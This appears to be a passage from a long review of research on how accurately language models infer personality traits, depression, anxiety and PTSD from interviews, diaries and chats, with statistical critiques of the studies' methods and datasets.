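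Pronouns are a subtler cue. Earlier research linked depression with frequent use of "I" and "me", so Lee and colleagues asked the model to rate how self-focused each person's language was. It gave 137 of the 140 people the same score, 8. People naturally say "I" often when interviewed about their lives, and a program that counts pronouns would probably be more useful here than a language model's general impression.

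Hesitations are harder to interpret. Anxious people may hesitate more, but people also pause to find a word or decide how much to tell a stranger. *Reading between the Lines* (2026) found that language models generally rated the severity of dementia more accurately from automatic transcripts that marked pauses than from human transcripts that did not. With one model, the average error fell from 1.29 to 1.17 points. So pauses can be informative, but one system might treat an "erm" as a sign of anxiety and another might treat it as a sign of dementia.

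Some of the signal may come from the interviewer's words rather than the participant's. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, trained models to detect depression using only the interviewer's half of the conversation. In a collection of Italian interviews, one type of model had an F1 score of 0.98 with the interviewer's words and 0.79 with the participant's. F1 is a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. In DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, where Ellie is the interviewer, the models picked up on questions such as whether someone still goes to therapy. Ellie's questions depend on the participant's answers, so they reveal something about the participant's history.

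This shortcut was less reliable on the DAIC-WOZ interviews that the researchers set aside for the final test. One type of model still did slightly better with Ellie's words (0.62 against 0.59), but the other did much worse (0.53 against 0.68). Lee and colleagues gave their model both sides of each interview, so Ellie's questions could have influenced its ratings, although this is less likely when a model is asked about specific symptoms than when a classifier is trained. Any accuracy that depends on Ellie's script would disappear in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

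### Why a bad week can look like a personality

None of these cues shows how long someone has felt or behaved this way, so a model could easily treat the woman's early waking as evidence of neuroticism. People also tend to look for support when something has gone wrong, so they may mostly talk to a chatbot during their worst weeks.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, studied how much these judgements change with the setting. They collected posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three per user from three different forums, and had GPT-4o fill in personality questionnaires as if it were the author. Posts in forums about depression and suicide got higher neuroticism scores than posts in a general forum, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between users. A rating meant to describe a stable trait therefore seems to depend partly on where and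 why the person is writing.

The study's main figure is less convincing. Harry and colleagues attribute about 74% of the variation in the profiles to differences within the same person and 26% to differences between people. But the 74% includes measurement error, which may be large. They extracted each trait from each post in two ways, and the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.06. They attribute this to calibration, but a difference in calibration alone does not lower a correlation.

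They also acknowledge that having only three posts per person inflates the share of variance between people. Even random numbers would give a share of about 25% if they calculated it from the plain variance of each person's average. Nobody in the study filled in a personality questionnaire, so there is no independent way to tell which scores were wrong.

Conversations from several weeks, on different subjects, would give a model a better basis for judging a trait. But an old conversation can also make someone seem depressed after they have recovered. Wu and colleagues built a component that learns how much weight to give the previous counselling session, but they had to test it on simulated clients because the DAIC-WOZ dataset has only one interview per person.

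### Chatbots that act on the inference

*Personality-Adaptive Conversational AI for Emotional Support* (2026) describes a chatbot that changes its style according to the user's apparent personality. After each message, five GPT-4 detectors, one for each Big Five trait, use the conversation so far to rate the trait as high, low or undecided. Fixed rules turn these ratings into instructions for the reply. Users who seem emotionally vulnerable get extra comfort, those rated low in openness get familiar topics, and those rated high in conscientiousness get organised guidance. The rules draw on the Zurich Model, a theory of people's needs for security, stimulation and closeness. If two instructions conflict, security takes priority over stimulation.

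The woman with the sick sister would probably get extra comfort, which seems right whatever her personality. But if the system stores the mark in her profile, it may still be comforting her a month later, when her sister is home and she wants help with a tax form.

The researchers tested the design without human users. In 20 conversations of six exchanges each, GPT-4 played people whose five personality traits were all at one extreme or all at the other. Half were with the adaptive chatbot and half with one that offered support without adapting. The adaptive system recognised the overall profile in 59 of 60 turns, though it was right about individual traits only 83% of the time. Another GPT model judged that all 60 adaptive replies met the user's personality needs, compared with 5 of the 60 non-adaptive replies. When the simulated users had a more realistic mixture of traits, accuracy on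 individual traits fell to 58%, mainly because the detectors left many traits undecided.

A simulation is a sensible first test of such software. This one showed that the parts work together, and it exposed the problem with mixed profiles before anyone vulnerable had used the system. It cannot show that real users would benefit, because no real people took part. GPT-4 both wrote the messages to fit a profile and identified the profile from them, which is probably easier than understanding someone who is guarded or contradictory. The instructions gave the simulated users traits but no separate passing moods, so the test could not show whether the system confuses the two.

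The design of the comparison also favoured the adaptive chatbot, because the judge assessed whether replies suited a personality profile and only that chatbot had instructions to tailor its replies to one. Models from other companies also gave the adaptive replies higher scores when they rescored the conversations, so the result does not depend on one judge. But agreement among models is not evidence that a distressed person would prefer those replies.

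Without such rules, a chatbot may adapt very little. Harry and colleagues described six kinds of user, such as distressed or driven, to three language models from 2024 and found that the replies differed little between them. They also tested three reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training. When they described the user as distressed, one reward model scored the same replies higher and the other two scored them lower. How a chatbot responds to distressed people could therefore depend on which reward model its developers chose.

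### Can a model's stated reasons be trusted?

Clinicians who receive a score will want to know the reason for it, and a language model can always give one. Loweimi and colleagues tested both the scores and the reasons. Their 111 participants, whose median age was 62, recorded themselves talking for a minute or two about daily life in Scotland during the COVID-19 lockdown, and filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS) on the same day. Relatively few had severe symptoms.

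The researchers used the chain-of-thought prompt described above with three fairly small models: Microsoft's Phi-4, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each model scored each of four transcripts of every recording three times. A person typed one transcript, and three versions of the speech-recognition program Whisper produced the others, getting 8.6 to 10.1% of words wrong.

The researchers measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 if repeated runs produce exactly the same differences between people and close to 0 if their results are unrelated. In table cells with an arrow, the first figure is for the human transcripts and the second is for the least accurate version of Whisper.

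| | Phi-4 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of anxiety scores (ICC) | 0.89 or higher throughout | 0.95 or higher throughout | 0.75 → 0.36 |
| Consistency of depression scores (ICC) | 0.89 or higher throughout | 0.95 or higher throughout | 0.82 → 0.38 |
| Correlation with HADS anxiety | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.48 → 0.41 | 0.45 → 0.34 |
| Correlation with HADS depression | 0.56 → 0.51 | 0.48 → 0.38 | 0.48 → 0.42 |
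| Cited keywords found in the transcript | 93–94% | 94–95% | 77–81% |

Phi-4 and Gemma gave nearly the same scores on every run, whichever transcript they had. Llama was less consistent, and with transcripts from the least accurate version of Whisper, its score for the same person could vary so much between runs that a single assessment would mean little. Choosing a better language model mattered much more than choosing a better version of Whisper.

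Even the consistent models were only moderately accurate. The highest correlation with the HADS was 0.56, so the two sets of scores shared about a third of their variation. Gemma was the most consistent of the three models, yet Phi-4's depression scores were closer to people's own answers. Zhu and colleagues also found high consistency but poor agreement with questionnaires when they studied personality.

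Phi-4's anxiety scores agreed slightly better with the HADS when they came from the least accurate transcripts. Loweimi and colleagues attribute this to Whisper's tendency to leave out hesitations, since "erm" was the word Phi-4 cited most often as evidence of anxiety. They argue that hesitations in older speakers reflect general arousal rather than anxiety, so removing them corrected a bias. The woman in the example could get a higher anxiety score just because of the way she talks.

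The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation rose by only 0.03, which could easily be chance with 111 people. With the most accurate version of Whisper it fell to 0.43, even though that version also leaves out hesitations. The prompt also told the models to look for hesitation markers and gave "erm" as an example. Some of the over-reading may come from these instructions, and a developer could fix that by changing a line of the prompt.

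The models agreed on scores far more than on the evidence for them. The correlation between two models' scores was as high as 0.87, but the keywords they cited as evidence hardly overlapped. Overlap here is the number of keywords two lists share, divided by the number of distinct keywords across both. If two models each cite five keywords and share one, the overlap is 1 in 9, or 0.11. The average overlap between models was 0.22 to 0.25 for anxiety and only 0.07 to 0.17 for depression. Even the same model often cited different keywords from one run to the next, with overlaps of 0.21 to 0.67.

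The reasons may still have been true. One model might cite the woman's early waking and another her worry about the doctor, and both would be reasonable evidence of anxiety. A correlation and an overlap are different kinds of measure, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. Even so, a clinician should not treat one model's keywords as the reason for a score, as Loweimi and colleagues warn.

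Finding a keyword in the transcript shows that the model did not make it up, but not that the word affected the score, and the prompt asked for keywords after the scores. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. If the explanation is that poor sleep raised the woman's anxiety score, changing her story so that she sleeps well should lower it. The paper argues that models' explanations help with such predictions, so it would be wrong to dismiss them all.

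Whisper happened to omit some hesitations from its transcripts, which provided a rough version of this test. Phi-4's anxiety scores changed by less than one point on average, so "erm" may have influenced them less than its place at the top of the keyword list suggests. Removing every "erm" and changing nothing else would be a much better test.

The method of Lee and colleagues avoids part of the problem, since anyone can see how much each of the 23 ratings adds to the predicted score. But the ratings still come from a language model, and nobody can see why it gave someone a 7 for sleep. Most of the symptom ratings corresponded to people's own answers on the PHQ-8, but the researchers had nothing to check the ten ratings of distorted thinking against.

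Loweimi and colleagues recommend relying only on keywords that appear across several runs or models. This would remove many stray keywords, but probably not "erm", because it was prominent in all three models' lists.

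## How accurately can models infer personality?

Correlations between language models' personality ratings and people's own answers to Big Five questionnaires range from slightly below zero to 0.72. The topic people discuss seems to affect the correlation at least as much as the choice of model.

### Facebook posts and essays

Early studies used written text. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook status updates and asked for Big Five scores, without giving the models any examples. The inferred scores had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own scores, ranging from 0.22 to 0.33 across traits. Errors were smaller for women and younger people on several traits, perhaps because of the models' training data or because these groups express themselves differently online.

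Piastra and Catellani (2025), in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, asked GPT-4 for a confidence score with each personality rating. The ratings were moderately accurate, but according to a 360info article about the study, the model often gave high confidence scores to ratings based on too little text. A chatbot may therefore report high confidence in an unreliable profile based on two short messages.

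### The Kent State interviews

Interviews are closer than Facebook posts to what people tell a chatbot about their troubles. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the Kent State University interview study, started with 555 interviews and kept the 518 from people who fully completed the BFI-10, a ten-statement personality questionnaire. Interviewers asked people what they had done the day before, about a difficult situation in their lives and how they were coping with it, and about one bad and one good event from roughly the past two weeks. The interviews averaged 2,955 words.

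In one study, four models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini, and mid-sized versions of Llama and DeepSeek) estimated people's answers and trait scores. The highest correlation was 0.27 for a single statement, "tends to be lazy", and 0.25 for a whole trait, conscientiousness. No model scored above 0.07 on neuroticism, openness or extraversion, whether or not the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, never exceeded 0.11.

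Average errors can make such results look better than they are. GPT-4.1 mini's smallest error was on openness, at 0.54 points on the five-point scale, but its correlation for that trait was 0.02. Most people's openness scores were close to the average, so even an uninformative guess near the middle was nearly right. The errors on conscientiousness and agreeableness were 1.31 and 1.47 points, and giving everyone the sample average would have been more accurate.

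All four models tended to overestimate these two traits. But people's own scores averaged 2.74 and 2.63, below the midpoint of 3, which is odd because most people describe themselves as fairly dependable and kind. Some of the apparent overestimation may therefore come from an unusual sample or from how the original studies recorded the answers.

The evidence that repeated runs give nearly identical scores comes from one model and 50 people. GPT-4.1 mini scored each person's interview three times, with the segments in a different order each time, and the reliability of the five trait scores was between 0.81 and 1.00. Different models also gave fairly similar trait scores, with agreement of 0.54 to 0.76 on the same kind of coefficient. Step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement between models to between 0.11 and 0.34, without consistently bringing their scores closer to people's own answers.

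Zhu and colleagues give an example of a model apparently mistaking a passing state for a lasting trait. A college student described a week of sorority recruitment, group activities and new friends. She had rated her own extraversion 2 out of 5, but GPT-5 mini rated it 4.5, even though its explanation included a warning that recruitment week "strongly shapes behavior and mood".

### What training on the interviews adds

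The same team then trained models on the interviews. In an early version of that work, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, every correlation was below 0.26, including those from fine-tuning and text embeddings. The final version, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), reverses this conclusion. The team trained models on about 80% of the participants and tested them on the remaining 104 or so. The table shows correlations with people's own scores.

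| Trait | GPT-5 mini, prompt only | Regression on OpenAI's largest embeddings | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini (two runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.25 | 0.42 and 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.25 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.09 and −0.14 |

This evidence suggests that the interviews contain information about personality, but that a model needs examples with known scores to use it. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, which analysed a large sample of answers to open-ended personality assessments, also supports the advantage of training. Agreement with self-reports rose as the scoring method became more customised and the models more sophisticated, and zero-shot scoring did worst.

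The size of the improvement is harder to trust. With about 104 test participants, a correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.80, and the researchers split the data into training and test groups only once. The two fine-tuning runs averaged 0.41 and 0.36 across all five traits, well below the result for conscientiousness.

New methods also explain only part of the change between the two versions. Both used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embedding model with the same kind of regression, but the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.07 in the early version and 0.48 in the final one. Splitting the data or preparing the transcripts differently might explain this, but a result that depends so much on such choices could easily change again.

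A trained model could also base its scores on which study a person came from. The interviews came from five earlier studies, each of a different group: firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, first-year college students, and other adults. Each study had some questions of its own, so a model could learn to recognise the group from them and give everyone in it a similar score. If the groups differ in average conscientiousness, this would raise the correlation even if the model could not detect differences between people in the same group.

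Group membership would have to explain about half of the variation in scores to produce a correlation of 0.72 by itself, which seems like too much. But the regression on the smaller OpenAI embeddings predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 interviews (0.58) than on all 414 (0.48). This fits the idea of a simple cue, such as someone's occupation or illness, which a model can learn to recognize from a few examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an untuned setting in the regression may be responsible. Testing the trained models within a single group, or on interviews from a sixth study, would help show how much the predictions depend on group membership.

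### Closer agreement without training

Other researchers have had much better results from prompts alone. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) gave seven commercial models recordings of people saying whatever came to mind, and short daily video diaries from a separate sample. They report agreement with self-ratings that matches or exceeds several established benchmarks, including the agreement between people's self-ratings and ratings by others. The Kent State team calls this agreement moderate, its term for correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

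The study, which had just over 160 participants, did not test the models against the participants' friends or family. The University of Michigan's press release about the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, acknowledges this after suggesting that AI may understand someone better than close family and friends do. The benchmark for that comparison comes from other research with different participants.

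In a later study by the same team, *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), six models used diaries by 108 people to score problematic tendencies such as detachment and disinhibition, rather than the Big Five. Participants spent about a minute each day describing that day's most significant event. The average of the six models' scores correlated with participants' own ratings at 0.32 to 0.61, with a mean of 0.42. Those ratings covered the same days as the diaries, which probably made them easier to match than a questionnaire about what someone is generally like.

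In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash held 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, four for each of five personality traits. One conversation began by asking whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. A second model scored each person's 20 transcripts together, and the participants then filled in a questionnaire with ten statements for each trait.

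The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. These figures are very imprecise because the sample was only 33 people. The true correlation for agreeableness could plausibly be as low as 0.04 or as high as 0.64. The researchers also describe the two methods' average scores for three traits as equivalent because the differences were not statistically significant, but they acknowledge that a sample this small could easily have missed a real difference.

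### Why do the results differ?

An obvious possible explanation for the Kent State benchmark's results is that the researchers removed punctuation and very common words from the transcripts before scoring. This step is routine in older kinds of text analysis, but language models rely on these words. The usual list includes "I", "not" and "too", so "not too bad" becomes "bad", and removing them could reverse the meaning of an answer.

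However, this does not seem to explain the weak results. In the follow-up study, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the interviews in conversational form, including the interviewer's questions. The correlation for conscientiousness was 0.16, compared with 0.20 in the benchmark, and the correlations for the other four traits stayed close to zero. It is also unclear how consistently the team removed the words. In a file of *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), the model's explanation for the student quotes phrases such as "nervous the first time we hung out", which the filter should have removed.

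A short questionnaire also lowers correlations, because random error in people's answers makes even a perfect judge look imperfect. The expected correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. In the Kent State data, the BFI-10's internal consistency, a rough measure of reliability, ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. A true correlation of 0.5 would therefore appear as about 0.33 for openness and 0.42 for conscientiousness. This may partly explain why Matšenas's team, which used ten statements per trait instead of two, found closer agreement. But measurement error of this size cannot reduce a strong correlation to 0.02.

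The Kent State models were fairly small, and larger ones might infer more from the same interviews. But GPT-5 mini did no better than the older GPT-4.1 mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, another fast, inexpensive model, did well in the guided conversations. Peters and Matz got better results on Facebook posts with models that were already old when the Kent State study appeared. All of these models are much less capable than the best ones of late 2026, so the studies may understate what a current chatbot can infer.

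Wright and colleagues found that the average of several models' scores agreed with self-reports better than individual models' scores did. Averaging helps when models make different mistakes, because some of them cancel out. The Kent State models made similar mistakes. On conscientiousness, three of them had correlations of 0.15, 0.22 and 0.25 with people's own scores, and their agreement with one another was 0.74. If their scores were equally spread out, the average of the three would have a correlation of about 0.23, lower than the best single model's. On neuroticism, the average's correlation would still be close to zero.

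The remaining difference is in the conversations themselves. The guided conversations included questions about behaviour relevant to each trait, and produced their best result for extraversion, which the Kent State models could not detect at all. Asking whether someone would rather be alone or call a friend is close to asking a questionnaire item, but an ordinary chat about insomnia or a divorce may never touch on the subject.

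But questions do not always need to target a trait. The diary prompt asked only about the day's main event, much like the Kent State questions about good and bad events. One important difference is probably the number of days. In the study by Ringwald and colleagues, people made about 15 entries of 120 words each. The total, around 1,800 words, is less than one average Kent State interview, but a bad day affects only one entry.

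This cannot be the whole explanation either, since Wright's team also got good results from people's spontaneous thoughts. People who can talk about anything may reveal more about themselves by what they choose. The Kent State interviewers mostly asked about a specific hardship, such as fires for firefighters or illness for patients, so much of what people said reflected their situation. A single request for support is therefore probably closer to the Kent State interviews than to the diaries, while a chatbot with memory may gradually collect something more like a diary.

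### What does a correlation mean for one person?

Suppose a chatbot has to decide whether someone is more or less neurotic than the average person. If the model's scores and the person's own scores both follow a bell curve, the chance of putting them on the correct side of the median is

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin. A correlation of 0.27 gives about 59%, and 0.5 gives 67%.

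The formula can be derived geometrically. When both scores are measured in standard deviations from their medians, the model's score equals r times the person's score plus √(1 − r²) times random noise. Plotting people's scores against the noise gives a round cloud of points that is equally dense in every direction. The model places people on the wrong side of the median if they fall in either of two opposite wedges of this cloud, each with an angle of arccos(r). The two wedges contain a share arccos(r)/π of people, and the model places everyone else on the correct side.

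| Study | What the model worked from | Correlation | Correct side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One interview, prompt only, best trait | 0.25 | 58% |
| Peters and Matz | Facebook posts, average of traits | 0.29 | 59% |
| Ringwald and colleagues | Two weeks or more of diaries, average of problematic tendencies | 0.42 | 64% |
| Matšenas and colleagues | Guided conversations, worst to best trait | 0.38–0.58 | 62–70% |
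| Zhu and colleagues | One interview, after fine-tuning, best trait | 0.72 | 75% |

Many of the mistakes concern people near the middle, for whom being placed in the wrong half matters little. But models are not much more accurate for people who clearly have a trait. If someone's neuroticism is one standard deviation above average, higher than about 84% of people's, a model has a 61% chance of placing them in the upper half if the correlation is 0.27, and a 72% chance if it is 0.5.

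Another way to judge a correlation is by how much it narrows down a person's likely score. Without any information, the best guess is the average. Using a well-calibrated model's estimate instead multiplies the typical error by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.27 therefore reduces the error by only 4%, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by 13%.

Weak correlations can still be useful when inferences only need to be right on average. A researcher comparing thousands of people can use them to detect real patterns, and an advertiser can profit from choosing the better of two messages 59% of the time. A chatbot that changes how it comforts a particular person needs to infer that person's traits more accurately.

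### Is self-report the right standard?

All of these figures measure accuracy against people's descriptions of themselves. Matšenas and colleagues call this kind of validation "inherently circular", because nobody can observe someone's true personality directly. Zhu and colleagues describe their models' scores as predictions of how people rate themselves, which partly reflects self-image.

The student with the busy week may have scored 2 on extraversion because she has preferred quiet evenings for years, or because she was comparing herself with unusually sociable friends. A roommate who saw her only that week might have agreed with the model. A model could be right about how someone comes across and still be wrong about how they see themselves, and which matters more depends on the purpose. For a chatbot offering company or suggesting a party, the student's own view of what she enjoys is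 probably the better guide.

People also know things about themselves that no observer does. Much of neuroticism is private worry, and a person who appears calm may lie awake every night. But people may be poor judges of traits that show mainly in how they treat others, so self-report is a more convincing standard for some traits than for others.

The Kent State models' neuroticism scores agreed strongly with one another (0.76) but had almost no correlation with people's self-ratings. This agreement may reflect something that people do not report about themselves, but it could also come from the effects of a bad week or a shared stereotype of how nervous people talk. Flaws in the self-report questionnaire are not in themselves evidence that the models are right. Ratings from friends and family and observations of later behavior would help distinguish these explanations.

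Wright and colleagues found that the models' personality scores also predicted people's daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. This is stronger support for the scores than a match with questionnaire answers alone, because it connects them to people's lives. But participants probably reported much of the behaviour and mental health data themselves, so the data are not fully independent of how they see themselves.

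Asking users whether a profile feels accurate is a much weaker check. In the guided-conversation study, people gave the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's profile the same average rating, about 4 out of 5 for each trait, even though the two profiles differed significantly on agreeableness and extraversion. If two profiles correlate at 0.5, one person in three would be above the median in one profile and below it in the other, so some participants probably accepted two conflicting descriptions of themselves.

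## How accurately can models screen for depression, anxiety and PTSD?

The October 2026 systematic review by Morales Gil and colleagues makes the best case for screening with language models. Across 18 studies, it reports that the models detect depression and anxiety with sensitivities of 84 to 93% and specificities of 80 to 96%. The PHQ-9 depression questionnaire has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85% when compared with clinicians' interviews, so the models appear to match or beat it.

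### What lies behind the best figures

The two highest figures, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 96%, match results from *Using Large Language Models to Detect Depression From User-Generated Diary Text Data*, a small study of 91 people's diaries. The sensitivity came from the ordinary version of GPT-3.5 and the specificity from a fine-tuned version, so neither version achieved both. The ordinary version's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 84%, which implies a specificity of about 76%.

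The reference standard may also have favoured the models. Of the 85 people who filled in the PHQ-9 at the start, 26 scored 10 or more, but a psychiatrist could override the score. If someone above the cut-off wrote "I feel better" a few days later, the researchers counted that entry as not depressed. This is reasonable because moods change within two weeks, but it means some labels came from the same words the models read.

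Few of the other studies in the review tested whether a model can infer depression or anxiety from what people say. Some measured how much users liked a chatbot, and several dealt with cognitive impairment, autism or schizophrenia. The best result for anxiety came from interviews with 51 people, where GPT-4's estimates correlated at 0.79 with scores on a social anxiety questionnaire. Those interviews followed a social anxiety scale, so people were already answering questions about the anxiety GPT-4 had to estimate.

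The review's largest test of language models on depression gave more modest results. It used sentences that 1,064 people had completed in a psychological test. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person with depression higher than a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.72 for zero-shot scoring and 0.84 for a classifier trained on text embeddings.

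Zero-shot scoring did much worse on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which can follow a frightening event and causes symptoms such as flashbacks and nightmares. Bartal, Jagodnik and colleagues (2024), in *AI and narrative embeddings detect PTSD following childbirth via birth stories*, tested GPT-3.5 on women's accounts of giving birth. According to the review, the sample was 1,295 women, and GPT-3.5 flagged only 20% of those whose questionnaire answers indicated PTSD (its sensitivity) and cleared 99% of the others (its specificity). Adding a few examples to the prompt raised sensitivity to only 24%. A classifier trained on embeddings of the same kind of stories had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75%.

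GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models may recognise far more cases. But the birth stories evidently contained useful information that GPT-3.5 did not use without training. A developer who had seen only its results on depression diaries would not have expected it to miss four out of five women with PTSD.

Evidence from routine care is scarcer but fairly encouraging. *Reading between the Lines* tested language models on interviews with 154 people who had come to a German clinic for dementia screening. On a seven-stage scale of depression severity, the best models came within 0.6 of a stage of the experts' ratings on average, without being given any examples. The interviewers had asked about mood, sleep and appetite, and nobody in the sample was severely depressed, which made large errors less likely.

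A second review, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Arias de la Torre, Dahl and colleagues, 2026), is even more favourable than the first. It examined ten studies and judged the models' performance comparable to that of the PHQ-9. However, nearly all of those studies used the PHQ-9 or PHQ-8 as the reference standard. They measured how well a model predicts the questionnaire's result, whereas the PHQ-9's own accuracy figures measure how well it predicts a clinician's diagnosis.

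The difference matters because the model's errors can add to the questionnaire's. Suppose the PHQ-9 agrees with clinicians' diagnoses 85% of the time, both for people with depression and for people without it, and a model agrees with the PHQ-9 at the same rate. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model will flag 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 of the people with depression, or just under 75%. The second product represents people whom the PHQ-9 misses but the model happens to flag. The model would then miss about a quarter of cases, compared with 15% for the PHQ-9, even though both have an 85% agreement rate.

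### The interviews behind much of the evidence

Half of the ten studies in that review used DAIC-WOZ or E-DAIC, the collections of interviews with Ellie. Ellie's questions alone can reveal who is depressed. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this, in their paper *DAIC-WOZ*, and showed how it happens.

Ellie has 191 prompts. In the second half of an interview, she may ask whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. If they say yes, she asks follow-up questions, such as how long ago they were diagnosed and whether they still go to therapy. A model that reads only Ellie's words can learn that participants who are asked these follow-up questions usually have depression. For one participant, the model relied on just four of these questions and ignored the rest of the conversation.

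One type of model had an F1 score of 0.88 when trained on Ellie's words and 0.85 when trained on the participant's. Another type scored 0.84 and 0.72. The second half of Ellie's script was as informative as the whole script, while the first half gave a score of only 0.60. Burdisso and colleagues then deliberately exploited the flaw by combining models trained on each side of the conversation. They got 0.90, the highest score anyone had reported from the text of these interviews.

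Those scores came from only 35 interviews, because the organisers had not made the labels for the final test set public. Of the 35 people, 12 counted as depressed, so recognising one more of them raises sensitivity by eight percentage points. Watawana and colleagues later tried similar models on the 47 interviews in the final test set. One model read only the participant's words, so it could not use Ellie's script. Its score fell from 0.85 on the 35 interviews to 0.59 on the 47. The researchers had chosen its settings to suit the 35, which probably explains part of the drop.

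The data also contain errors. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) leaves out ten sessions with known problems, including transcripts that do not line up with the audio, missing questions and labels that contradict the PHQ-8 score. Cut-offs for depression also differ between datasets. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tests one dataset at three cut-offs on a clinician-rated scale (8, 17 and 24) because no single cut-off is obviously right.

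A zero-shot model does not train on the labels, so it cannot learn the shortcut in Ellie's script. But it can still use a participant's statement that they have been diagnosed with depression, which someone asking a chatbot for help with insomnia might never mention. High scores on DAIC-WOZ are therefore weak evidence that a model can screen accurately in ordinary conversations. The dataset remains useful for comparing methods, and even *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) relies on it and on E-DAIC.

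### A chatbot that asks, and a model that reads clinical notes

HopeBot avoids most of these problems because it asks about every symptom on the PHQ-9. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, adds up the total. In the trial with 132 adults, *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbot's totals were not systematically higher or lower than those from the form. The typical difference was one point, and about 95% of differences were four points or less.

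Small differences in score still matter near a cut-off, and for 37 participants (28%), HopeBot's total fell into a neighbouring severity band, such as moderate instead of mild. No clinician assessed the participants, so it isn't clear which total was more accurate. Of the 75 participants asked which result they trusted more, 53 chose HopeBot's, often because it had explained the questions. Almost nine in ten participants had a degree and most used language models regularly, so the trial provides little evidence about people who might struggle with either format.

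Models can also screen people from their health records, without a questionnaire. In *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 85 clinicians' notes about 22 patients aged 15 to 17 at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. The models looked for 16 kinds of symptom. The smallest, FLAN-T5, found 55% of the symptoms that human readers had marked, and 78% of its findings were correct. Llama 3 found 90%, but only a third of its findings were correct. For example, it treated a message about delayed laboratory results as a sign that the patient was sad.

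The researchers then used FLAN-T5's output to distinguish 462 teenagers with depression from 462 without it. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.71. It identified 52% of the depressed teenagers, and 78% of those it flagged were depressed.

That 78% depends on half of the sample having depression. The study cites a national estimate that 8% of teenagers are depressed. At that rate, and with the specificity of about 86% that the figures imply, about 24% of flags would be correct. Clinicians had also already met these patients and written down what seemed important. The result therefore supports using a model to help doctors search long records, but not to judge teenagers from their own chats.

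### A test against clinical diagnoses

In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to psychological inference. They used the 555 Kent State interviews, in which the interviewers asked about stress, coping and support but never directly about psychiatric symptoms. Clinicians separately assessed the same people with the SCID, a structured interview for diagnosing mental disorders.

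According to the SCID, 81 people (15%) had major depression, 150 (27%) had an anxiety disorder and 125 (23%) had PTSD. About 52% had at least one current disorder. Five models read each transcript without any examples in the prompt. For each condition, they wrote a short explanation and then answered "yes" or "no".

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the SCID. The last row is for a hypothetical program that always gives the more common answer, which is "no" for each specific condition and "yes" for any disorder.

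| | Depression | Anxiety disorder | PTSD | Any disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| DeepSeek | 78% | 62% | 73% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 49% | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 72% | 81% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini | 85% | 68% | 79% | 65% |
| Same answer for everyone | 85% | 73% | 77% | 52% |

An accuracy of 86% for depression is only about one percentage point better than answering "no" for everyone. For anxiety, every model did worse than that baseline. GPT-4.1 mini had the highest accuracy for each specific condition but the lowest for "any disorder", the only category in which "yes" was usually right. This may be because it answered "no" more often than the other models.

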